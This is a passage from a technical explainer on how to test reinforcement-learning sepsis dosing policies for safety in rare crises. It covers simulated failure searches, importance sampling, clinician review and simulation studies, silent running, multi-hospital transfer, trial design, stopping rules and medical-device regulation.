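Changing one variable can create a patient who could not exist. Lactate that stays very high for 24 hours would normally come with changes in blood acidity, blood pressure and urine output. If the rest of the record still looks healthy, the policy has to extrapolate, and the dose it recommends may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real shock. Testers should change related variables together, as in the blood pressure test, and check that real patients resemble the edited one. They should also convert changes measured in standard deviations into clinical units to catch impossible values. If lactate averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2, a value two standard deviations below average is −1.5, which is impossible.

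Experts must also agree in advance which way the dose should move. The right direction is fairly clear for a MAP of 45 but less so for lactate alone. Wang and colleagues penalise heavy vasopressor use in MedGym partly because it can raise lactate by reducing blood flow to the gut. If lactate is high but MAP is adequate, a doctor might reasonably look for another cause before raising the dose.

A policy may change treatment in the right direction but by too little. The audit summarises the lactate test with a rank correlation, which was +1 for HCT-RL. It would also have been +1 if treatment had risen by 0.1% instead of 10%. In a patient with severe shock, raising norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.11 µg per kg per minute would pass the test but probably do very little. The tester therefore needs to compare the dose with the thresholds in the hazard scenarios.

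The blood pressure test's formula is flawed because it compares the steepness of the two responses but ignores their direction. Suppose that, for each standard deviation MAP falls, a policy cuts the dose by 0.02 when only MAP changes and by 0.05 when the other signs worsen too. This policy withdraws the drug fastest from the sickest patients, but it passes because the formula gives 0.05 − 0.02 = +0.03. If the formula accounted for direction, the result would be −0.03.

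Both tests also average over all test patients, so they could miss a policy's wrong response to the 1% who are in crisis. The tester should repeat them on crisis records alone. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* presents the audit as a screen that can rule out an unsafe policy but can't show that a policy improves outcomes.

### Searching for failures

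Test cases chosen by hand reveal only the failures that somebody thought of. A search program can run a simulator many times and concentrate on the conditions that produce the worst results. *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) used patient data to test a system that monitors people through body sensors, changing the simulated patient during the test. This adaptive method found failures more effectively than a non-adaptive version, and its advantage was largest when it concentrated on critical situations.

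Published searches of this kind for sepsis policies are hard to find, and the closest example comes from diabetes. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) looked for nights when an automatic insulin pump would let a patient's glucose fall to 70 mg/dL or below. It used an older version of the simulator from the virtual diabetes trial described earlier. Each run varied the evening meal, the length of the overnight fast and 61 features of the patient's body.

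The search first simulated 1,000 nights and found the 1% with the lowest glucose. It then shifted its sampling towards similar conditions and repeated the process. In a final set of 100,000 nights for each of three patients, it produced 2 to 10 times as many low-glucose episodes as ordinary random sampling.

However, the search converged on one type of failure, which involved overeating. It could have missed other dangerous combinations, so a tester should start several searches from different conditions and run a separate search for each hazard scenario. The simulated patients also have to be realistic. When O'Kelly and colleagues drew patients from a broad statistical model, about 40% became dangerously unwell even without a pump fault, so they made only small changes to patients already known to be realistic.

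A search deliberately exaggerates how often failures occur. To recover the real rate, the tester weights each simulated case by how much more or less common it is in reality:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{case } i \text{ fails}\}.$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the conditions in case $i$ in reality, $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the search, and the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 1% of real patients have a crisis, but the tester makes crises half of 1,000 simulated cases:

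| Group | Cases | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 500 | 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02 | 100 | 2.00 |
| No crisis | 500 | 0.99 / 0.50 = 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |
| All | 1,000 | | 101 | 3.98 |

The policy failed in 10.1% of the simulated cases, but its estimated real-world failure rate is 0.398%. Random sampling would have needed about 50,000 cases to include 500 crises. Avoiding random sampling saves more cases when failures are rarer. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that a failure with a probability of one in a billion may require billions of random simulations.

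The single failure outside a crisis contributes almost as much to the estimate as the 100 crisis failures combined, and without it the estimate would be about half as large. Oversampling crises gives a precise failure rate for crises, here 20%, but leaves fewer cases for measuring failures elsewhere. The tester should report the 20% separately, since it needs no weighting and how often the policy fails in a crisis is the more urgent question.

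Weights can become very large if a failure occurs under conditions that are common in reality but rare in the search. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) prevents this by mixing ordinary cases with those from the search. If the tester draws at least a tenth of all cases from the real-world distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

The arithmetic is the same as in importance sampling on patient records, but the tester doesn't have to estimate doctors' habits because she chose $q$ herself. She still has to estimate $p$ from real patients. If 3% of them have a crisis instead of 1%, the same simulations give a failure rate of about 0.8%, twice the original estimate. To account for crises that the policy would cause or prevent, the tester has to start the simulation at admission and let the policy treat the patient throughout.

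## Testing with clinicians and in hospitals

Developers need clinicians and working wards to learn whether doctors would accept, question or overrule a recommended dose, and whether a hospital's computers would deliver it in time, because simulated patients can't show either. They usually begin with expert review, then experiment with doctors and run the system silently, without showing clinicians its advice. The last step is a trial in which the advice changes treatment, which few have reached. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that no hospital had adopted a system for recommending sepsis treatment, which they attribute to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide.

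### Expert review

Nobody can review a policy's advice for every recorded decision. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of decisions to review. They searched 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with 102,844 hourly time points, for groups of similar patients with a MAP below 65 whose doctors had chosen different treatments. They kept only groups in which at least two treatments had each been given to more than ten patients. This left 19 groups, which they call decision regions. In these regions, the policy chooses no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or fluid and a vasopressor together. It follows common practice everywhere else.

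The team trained three policies with different rewards. All three scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling. Their effective sample sizes were above 700, far larger than those of most of the sepsis policies described earlier. Clinicians then examined each region's average patient, the recommended treatment and the changes that usually followed each option.

Much of the advice made sense to the reviewers. In one region with borderline pressure, doctors usually gave a vasopressor, but two of the policies recommended waiting. The reviewers thought this reasonable because the patients' lactate and urine output were not worrying. Other advice was harder to accept. In another region, patients needed high levels of oxygen and had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor, yet the advice was to give more of both, at the risk of flooding their lungs. In the two regions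 with the most severe low pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment at all.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned policies assigned little benefit to any treatment because so many of these patients died under all of them. Whatever the cause, a policy with a good average and a respectable effective sample size failed in the states that matter most, and clinicians noticed this from a short list of recommendations.

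The method can miss rare crises because a critical state never becomes a decision region if fewer than ten patients in that state received each treatment. Nobody then reviews the state separately, so the validator has to add cases from each hazard scenario by hand, as with Matsson's typical cases.

Reviewers who know what the policy advised may also find reasons to justify it. The panel in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* avoided this by scoring every possible treatment before seeing any advice. Five critical-care doctors, each with 15 to 22 years of experience, rated 14 to 16 options per patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The study treats the top-scoring options as optimal, and each patient had between one and four of them.

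Such scores are still opinions. When other critical-care physicians made decisions about the same six patients without help, they chose an optimal treatment only 47% of the time, and as a group they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient. One reviewer's approval of a recommendation is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than several reviewers independently judging a dose indefensible.

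*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a planned "Clinician Turing Test", in which 350 clinicians from six American hospitals will each read nine cases of sepsis or severe lung failure and try to tell a program's recommendations from treatments that real clinicians gave. If they can't, the protocol would count this as a strong early sign of safety. But a policy that had learned to leave low blood pressure untreated, as the recorded clinicians often did, could pass, while one that improved on ordinary care might fail. The nine cases may also include no crises unless the organisers deliberately select some.

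### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Developers often point out that a doctor makes the final decision, implying that she will catch a dangerous recommendation. Researchers at Imperial College London tested this assumption in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, wrote down doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written these six recommendations themselves. Four were sensible, and two were extreme under- or overdoses. The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses.

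The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones, leaving about six unquestioned. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" argued against the doctor's decision. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted a dangerous dose they had at first rejected.

Doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanation on it or return to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong. It is therefore doubtful that on-screen explanations protect against unsafe advice.

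Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The doctors worked at the pace of a ward round, had already committed to a dose, and knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. A third of the recommendations were dangerous, and obviously so. A doctor who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row will probably be less alert to the next one.

The 2026 experiment with 228 critical-care physicians used a real model whose mistakes were subtler. On old records, the model's policy scored 2.97 points above the clinicians overall. It scored 2.98 points below them among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, and 1.43 below among patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Neither shortfall was statistically significant alone, but in both groups the model did significantly worse, relative to the clinicians, than among other patients. Its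 relative performance did not drop in this way among patients with high organ-failure scores. A validator who splits the results only by severity could therefore miss the patients for whom the model's advice is weakest.

The physicians then decided on treatment for four to six written cases, chosen for their complexity. The researchers assigned them at random to see the model's single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also made one decision without advice:

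| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice changed decisions statistically significantly compared with no advice, although showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as by keeping the fluid and changing the vasopressor, and these adjusted plans were much better than the original recommendation.

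This is encouraging, but the advice also misled physicians. They chose the model's exact recommendation 27% of the time with advice and 8% without it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Warnings also did harm when the options to avoid included good treatments, reducing physicians' use of those options from 15.5% to 4.1%. So even a system designed only to warn against dangerous treatments can lead a doctor to avoid the right dose if a warning is false.

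The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, working at a computer with no deteriorating patient present. Neither experiment tested physicians in a crisis, when they have less time to reconsider and their hands are more likely to be busy.

A validator can still use the results to estimate how well doctors' judgement would protect patients. Suppose a policy recommends a dangerous dose for 12 of the 60 patients in the invented crisis group. If doctors stop 83% of these doses, two patients still receive one. If a tired doctor working alone at night stops only half, six do. Doctors would also reject about 14 of the 48 sound recommendations, at the 29% rate seen in the simulation. An estimate that assumes doctors always follow the policy therefore overstates both its harm and its benefit.

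A safety case should treat the doctor as one barrier with a measured failure rate. To measure that rate, the validator can simulate a patient's sudden collapse, include dangerous advice only rarely, and record how long staff take to correct the dose. By the rule of three, staff must catch about 60 dangerous recommendations without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence. The exercise should include more than one junior doctor and some night sessions.

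Good advice may also go unused in a crisis. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* observed 25 physicians thinking aloud. They resisted the system's involvement in standard decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure, but were more open to it on matters of judgement, such as how much fluid to give.

### Silent running

In silent running, a system receives live data and calculates its advice, but the staff treating the patient don't see that advice. This exposes faults that tests on old records can miss. For example, a research database may list a lactate result under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it 40 minutes later. A policy tested on that database uses the result before any doctor could have known it. On a live feed, the policy can't use the result until the laboratory reports it.

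Delays like this matter most in an emergency. The invented patient's pressure collapsed at 10:00, and her MAP had fallen to 43 by 10:08. If the hospital's record updates only once an hour, the system would still have a MAP of 72 at 10:08 and recommend no change. The validator should log both when staff took each measurement and when it arrived, and compare the recommendation with the patient's true condition at the time.

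During silent running, the validator can also ask the doctor on duty, on the same day, why she gave less vasopressor than the policy recommended. A family may have asked to stop treatment, or a sensor may have slipped. The doctor will remember such reasons even if the chart never mentions them. Asking her can therefore uncover some of the unrecorded reasons that make estimates from old records unreliable.

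A silent trial can't show what would have happened if doctors had followed the policy's advice. Suppose a hospital runs a policy silently for 2,000 patients with sepsis, 20 of whom have a crisis. The policy recommends the highest vasopressor level for all 20, and doctors give it to two. The hospital learns what the policy recommends in 20 new crises but sees the result of that treatment in only two. The other 18 show how patients fare on lower doses. Like older records, the log also omits any crises that the policy would have caused.

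The hospital also needs to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarming log entry. If the system detects a collapse that staff have missed, a researcher who sees the alert can hardly ignore it, but intervening changes the outcome under study. The simplest rule is to put the patient first, record the intervention and analyse that case separately.

### Moving to another hospital

A policy can give similar advice in two hospitals and have good evidence behind it in only one. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, developed a policy for deciding when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. They trained and tuned it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and then applied it to three outside databases. The doses are norepinephrine in µg per kg per minute:

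| Records | Patients | Doctors gave vasopressin | Median norepinephrine dose when they started it | Policy would give vasopressin | Median norepinephrine dose when it would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | 3,056 | 48% | 0.28 | 87% | 0.16 |
| eICU, 208 American hospitals | 910 | 20% | 0.68 | 89% | 0.35 |
| University of Pittsburgh, 18 hospitals | 6,251 | 24% | 0.60 | 87% | 0.20 |

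The policy would give vasopressin to nearly the same share of patients everywhere, but doctors' habits differed widely. In the eICU hospitals, only one patient in five received it, and doctors usually waited until the norepinephrine dose was more than twice the dose at which Boston doctors started vasopressin. Those records therefore hold much less evidence about starting early. Each new hospital needs its own coverage report, of the kind described earlier, because coverage in Pittsburgh can't be inferred from good coverage in Boston.

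The same variable can also mean something different in another hospital's records. At the onset of shock, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were on a ventilator, compared with 1% of the MIMIC-IV patients. A gap this large probably reflects how the databases record ventilation as well as how sick the patients were. The policy uses ventilation as an input, so two similar patients in different databases could have different input values.

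Emergency departments are a harder test again. Shock often begins before a patient reaches intensive care, but MIMIC-IV and eICU contain only intensive care data. A patient who has just arrived in the emergency department may have no arterial line, lactate result or history of doses. If the software fills in a missing lactate with a typical value of 1.8 mmol/L, a patient whose true lactate is 8 will look fairly well. Validators should therefore test a policy on data from the first hour in the emergency department, without filling in missing values, before anyone uses it there.

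A policy can become less reliable over time, just as it can when it moves to another hospital. Nguyen and colleagues warn that changes in practice can make sepsis systems less accurate, and they call for prospective tests with safety outcomes before such systems guide resuscitation. A hospital should repeat silent running after a major change to its guidelines, monitors or record system. Few hospitals see enough crises to do this alone (one with 500 sepsis patients a year would see about five), so they need to pool their results, using the same written definitions.

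### Better outcomes when doctors happened to agree

Two recent studies reported better outcomes among patients whose care resembled a policy's advice. One of them tested VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), VentPilot's developers built it with data from 3,002 adults at a Korean hospital and tested it with data from 283 adults at that hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Patients whose treatment was closer to its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Korean test group and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

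Nobody assigned these patients to be treated according to VentPilot's advice, so doctors may agree with it more often when a patient is easy to manage. The same problem affects plots of mortality against dose difference. Nonalgorithmic notes that VentPilot's developers acknowledge these limits and ask for further clinical evaluation.

Kalimouttou and colleagues' vasopressin study is larger and more careful. Across the validation data, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions about vasopressin matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The team adjusted for changes in the patients' condition over time and tested whether hidden causes could explain the result. One test looked for an effect on whether a patient died in an odd- or even-numbered block of time, which no treatment should affect. An apparent effect would have revealed a fault in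 the analysis.

Randomised trials are a useful check on the size of the policy's apparent benefit. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the policy's odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to about 35% dying, a relative risk of 0.88. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, cites pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs with a relative risk of 0.95 and an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The policy's apparent benefit is close to the most favourable end of that interval. *ABC'S of AI* therefore advises caution, but adds that better timing could plausibly produce more benefit than the trials found.

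In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah stresses that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The policy would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, so much of its advice is to start the drug early in almost everyone, which a trial can test without any software.

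*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes such a trial. It compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute with waiting until it reaches 0.4. If the lower threshold doesn't save lives, the policy's estimated benefit will be much harder to believe. If it does, the result will support starting vasopressin early but won't show that choosing the moment for each patient adds any benefit.

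### Trials in people

Frost and colleagues found that only three of the 50 studies in their review had tested a policy prospectively in people. Two more used a simulator, and the other 45 used only old records. The three human studies dealt with blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes trial was a proof of concept, and the incontinence study was a pilot. None of the three concerned sepsis or sudden circulatory failure.

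*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) also notes that most intensive-care studies focus on developing models rather than testing them prospectively. More trials may follow, as HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the vasopressin team plans to use its model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally.

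A trial big enough to measure average survival can still be far too small to show how a policy performs in crises. If one patient in 100 has a crisis, observing 300 crises under a policy requires treating 30,000 patients with it. A comparison group of the same size brings the total to 60,000. Ten hospitals that each enrol 600 patients a year would need ten years to reach that number.

The number required depends on how large a harm the trial has to detect. These figures assume that half of crisis patients die under usual care, that the trial has two equal groups, and that it should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold:

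| Death rate in a crisis under the policy | Crises needed in each group | Patients in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 | 7,200 |
| 65% | 167 | 33,400 |
| 60% | 385 | 77,000 |
| 55% | 1,562 | 312,400 |

A large trial could therefore detect a disastrous policy, but almost no trial that enrols every patient with sepsis could detect an increase from 50% to 55%.

Comparing only the patients who had a crisis can also mislead, because the policy may change who has one. Suppose each group contains 10,000 patients. Under usual care, 100 have a crisis and 50 of them die. Under the policy, 200 have a crisis, often a milder one, and 80 of them die. The death rate among patients who have a crisis falls from 50% to 40%, yet 30 more people die. Researchers should therefore report how often crises occurred in each group and divide the number of deaths during crises by the number of patients assigned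 to that group.

### Enrolling the patients who matter

A trial can observe more crises by enrolling patients who are likely to have one. If 10% of patients on high doses of norepinephrine have a crisis, a trial of 3,000 such patients would include about 300 crises. That rate is plausible, given how often blood pressure fell sharply when nurses changed norepinephrine syringes. The results would apply only to patients like those enrolled, and the trial would miss any crises that the policy causes in patients who seemed to be at low risk.

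Researchers can also enrol patients when the crisis begins, so that every participant is in the state being studied. But a patient with a MAP of 43 can't give consent, and staff have no time to open a randomisation website. Researchers can obtain consent on admission or, where the law allows it, seek approval to begin treatment and ask for consent afterwards.

Assigning whole hospitals to a strategy avoids having to randomize each patient during an emergency. In a cluster-crossover trial such as VASSPR, a hospital follows one strategy for a period and then switches to the other. VASSPR builds the strategy into routine care and lets clinicians depart from it when they think a patient needs something different. This is safer for patients and closer to real use, but it makes a difference between the strategies harder to detect. If 80% of patients receive early vasopressin in one period and 30%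 in the other, the expected difference in outcomes is only half of the drug's full effect, and the trial needs about four times as many patients as it would with full adherence.

Clinicians must be free to override a learned policy in a trial, especially in a crisis. Researchers should record every override and the reason for it. Otherwise, a policy that gives dangerous advice may look safe because clinicians kept ignoring it.

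### Stopping rules

Most trials have an independent committee that reviews the results as they come in and can stop the trial early. Overall mortality can hide a policy's failure in crises, so the committee needs a separate stopping rule for crises, written before the trial starts.

Suppose that half of crisis patients die under usual care, and that the committee will stop the trial if at least 15 of the first 20 crisis patients treated under the policy die. If the policy is no worse than usual care, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 2%. If the policy raises the death rate to 80%, the chance of stopping is also about 80%. But the committee would have to wait for about 2,000 patients to enter the policy group before it had seen 20 in crisis, and at the 80% death rate, about six of those 20 would die who would have lived under usual care.

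The committee can prevent some of those deaths by tracking earlier signs of trouble that accumulate much faster, such as hazardous recommendations, minutes with a MAP below 55, and how often doctors overrule the policy. Some events should pause the trial the first time they happen, such as a system stopping a patient's norepinephrine because a sensor failed. It should also take less evidence to stop the trial for harm than to declare a benefit, because delaying a useful system by mistake is less serious than letting a harmful one kill patients.

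### Monitoring after release

Routine use will eventually provide more crises than any trial. Hospitals that together treat 30,000 patients with sepsis a year will see about 300 of these crises. If the death rate in them rose from 50% to 60%, there would be about 180 deaths instead of 150, a difference of 3.5 standard errors. An alert monitoring team would notice the increase if someone was counting crises. Voluntary incident reports can't replace this count, because a nurse whose patient dies of septic shock has little reason to blame the dosing software.

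Comparing patients treated under the policy with those from earlier years becomes less reliable as other treatments change. A staggered release, in which some hospitals start a year later than others, provides a comparison from the same period. It also preserves records of patients treated without the policy. Once nearly all doctors follow the policy's advice, new records will include too few patients given other doses to show whether those doses would have worked better.

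Developers have to repeat part of this work each time they update the policy. If they retrain it every three months, the year's 300 crises are split among four versions, about 75 each. They can combine the results only if they show that the versions give nearly the same advice in the hazard scenarios.

### Reporting standards and regulation

DECIDE-AI, an international guideline published in 2022, covers the first small studies in which an AI system influences real care. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers following it should describe the intended patients and users, how closely users followed the advice, any errors and their consequences for safety, and how people worked with the system. DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting, so a study with no crisis patients can comply with it fully.

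In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. It revised its guidance on which software this covers in January 2026. To be exempt, software must, among other conditions, let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A doctor has little time to do this when a decision is urgent. The legal exemption also doesn't cover software that analyses patterns or signals from monitors, which could include a continuous blood-pressure trace. A policy that recommends vasopressor doses in a crisis would therefore probably count as a device.

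If the policy controls the pump directly, the FDA's September 2023 guidance on physiological closed-loop devices applies. This guidance comes closest to recommending evidence on rare states. It recommends that developers analyse hazards, test the device against disturbances and differences between patients, and specify a safe fallback for when automatic control fails. Much of this evidence can come from simulators and laboratory tests. Like other FDA guidance, it is not binding, and it sets no minimum number of real patients in crisis on whom the device must be tested.

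The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts software in the highest risk class if decisions based on the software's information could cause death or irreversible harm, which would almost certainly include a sepsis dosing policy. Closed-loop systems that largely determine a patient's treatment are in the same class. Developers of such devices must normally run a clinical investigation and keep collecting clinical data after release.

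The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Developers must manage foreseeable risks, use representative data, identify gaps in the data, and design the system so that people can oversee it without trusting it too readily. They must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest, so the current text may give a later date.

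None of these documents sets a minimum number of patients in a rare critical state that a developer must study, or a maximum death rate among them. The general duties to analyse hazards and foreseeable risks cover such states, but the developer proposes the scenarios and thresholds, and the regulator or approval body judges whether they are adequate. So a reviewer who wants separate results for a MAP below 55 will usually have to ask for them.
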